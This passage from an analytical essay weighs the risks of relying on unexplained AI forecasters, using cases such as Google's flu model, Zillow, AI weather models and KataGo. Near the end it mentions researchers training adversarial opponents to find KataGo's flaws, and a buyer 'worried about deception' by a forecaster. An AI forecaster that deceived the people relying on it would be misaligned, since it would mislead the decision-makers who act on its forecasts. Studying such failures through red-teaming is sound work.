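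His objection had some basis. No country has signed a comparable treaty, and he noted that AI experts had sometimes predicted AI's development better than superforecasters had. But he objected only after seeing numbers he disliked. The same low numbers from both systems might have been reasonable, since governments rarely agree to intrusive inspections of a technology they value.

A user could make such exceptions more honestly by deciding in advance which questions are too unusual for the AI. He could also write down his own probability each time he overrules it, then compare his Brier score with the AI's once enough of those questions have resolved. But the questions that seem most unusual are often among the slowest to resolve.

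The case is a problem for the market-selection argument because Alexander is about as sympathetic to AI forecasting as a user can be. He believes these systems match the best human forecasters, and he would like politicians to listen to them. If he can set aside a forecast that threatens his own plans, a minister with less faith in AI will find it even easier to do so.

### Explained forecasters fail too

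A defender of unexplained forecasts can reply that explained models and human experts also fail when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues used the epidemic model and the genetic models, which are simple enough to read, to show how underspecification works. Economists had written the equations in the models that Robert Lucas criticised in the 1970s. The physics-based system missed far more heat records than the AI models did. Failures under changed conditions therefore count against unexplained forecasters only if they are worse than those of the alternatives or come with less warning.

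Organisations can also limit the damage by watching for a break and changing forecasters when one comes. In the example of A and B, a buyer would typically need about eight independent questions after the break to detect A's collapse, because the gap is so large. If the buyer switches to B a quarter of the way through each break, A remains the better choice until breaks make up about 19% of cases, instead of 5.4%. This works for flu and house prices, where results arrive weekly, but not when the first result is a war that the forecaster failed to predict.

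Retraining has a mixed record. It helps most when the next change in conditions resembles the last one and no one is trying to make the model fail. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, developers tested WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on past cyclones as well as general weather data, on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its forecasts of track, strength and size were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. This suggests that developers can correct a known weakness such as underestimated winds. But Google's flu model failed in a new way after it was retrained following 2009, and attackers kept finding ways around KataGo's training.

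Keeping a second forecaster is more dependable, provided it works differently from the first. Other AI weather models would have been a poor backup on record-breaking days because they made similar errors. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported in a press release (KIT, 2026) that Zhang's team wanted to add simulated extremes to the training data and combine AI with physics. Until then, the team said, physics-based models would remain indispensable for the most extreme events. The European forecasting center still runs both AI and physics-based models.

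A failing model can be worth combining with another one. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's flu estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits, while a simple projection from official figures a few weeks old was off by 0.31. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information that Google's model had used poorly.

### When an explanation would have given warning

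People can anticipate that a forecast may fail if its explanation shows that it depends on something that might change. For example, anyone who can read the epidemic model's equation knows that early case counts don't show how long people stay infectious, and can find out by following some patients. An unexplained forecast of the peak would fit the same case counts, but the minister wouldn't know from it what to check. Similarly, before anyone had used a pneumonia model to send patients home, doctors read it and saw that it treated asthma as protective.

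Google's flu model might have benefited from the same kind of scrutiny. Its formula was simple, but Google never published the full list of search terms. An outside expert who saw terms that people also search for in a normal winter, or after watching the news, could have predicted errors in an unusual year. The expert still couldn't have predicted when the errors would occur or how large they would be.

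Reasons for its forecasts would probably have helped Zillow less. Its executives already knew that the forecasts depended on recent price trends continuing. They misjudged how large the errors could be, and how many houses they could safely own while they were still learning the size of those errors.

For the weather models, knowing what was in the training data was more useful than an explanation of any single forecast. Sun's team could explain the success in Dubai by searching for similar storms elsewhere. But general knowledge of how a model works can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that AI models without physics would struggle beyond their training data, and expected that the newer models, which give a range of outcomes, would probably struggle too. In most of Wessel's tests on record heat, however, the newer models beat the physics-based system.

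Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training opponents to search for flaws in its play. Nobody is known to have predicted the weakness by reading KataGo's lines of play, although any user can view them. A buyer worried about deception may therefore learn more by hiring someone to attack the forecaster than by asking for explanations.

AI forecasters of world events can at least list the past cases they rely on. Schwarz said they reason much as human forecasters do, by looking at what happened the last ten times something similar occurred. Alexander did not give the systems' reasons for their treaty forecasts. If the systems had relied mainly on arms-control talks, he could have asked whether inspecting a data center is like inspecting a missile silo, and what the forecast would be if it isn't.
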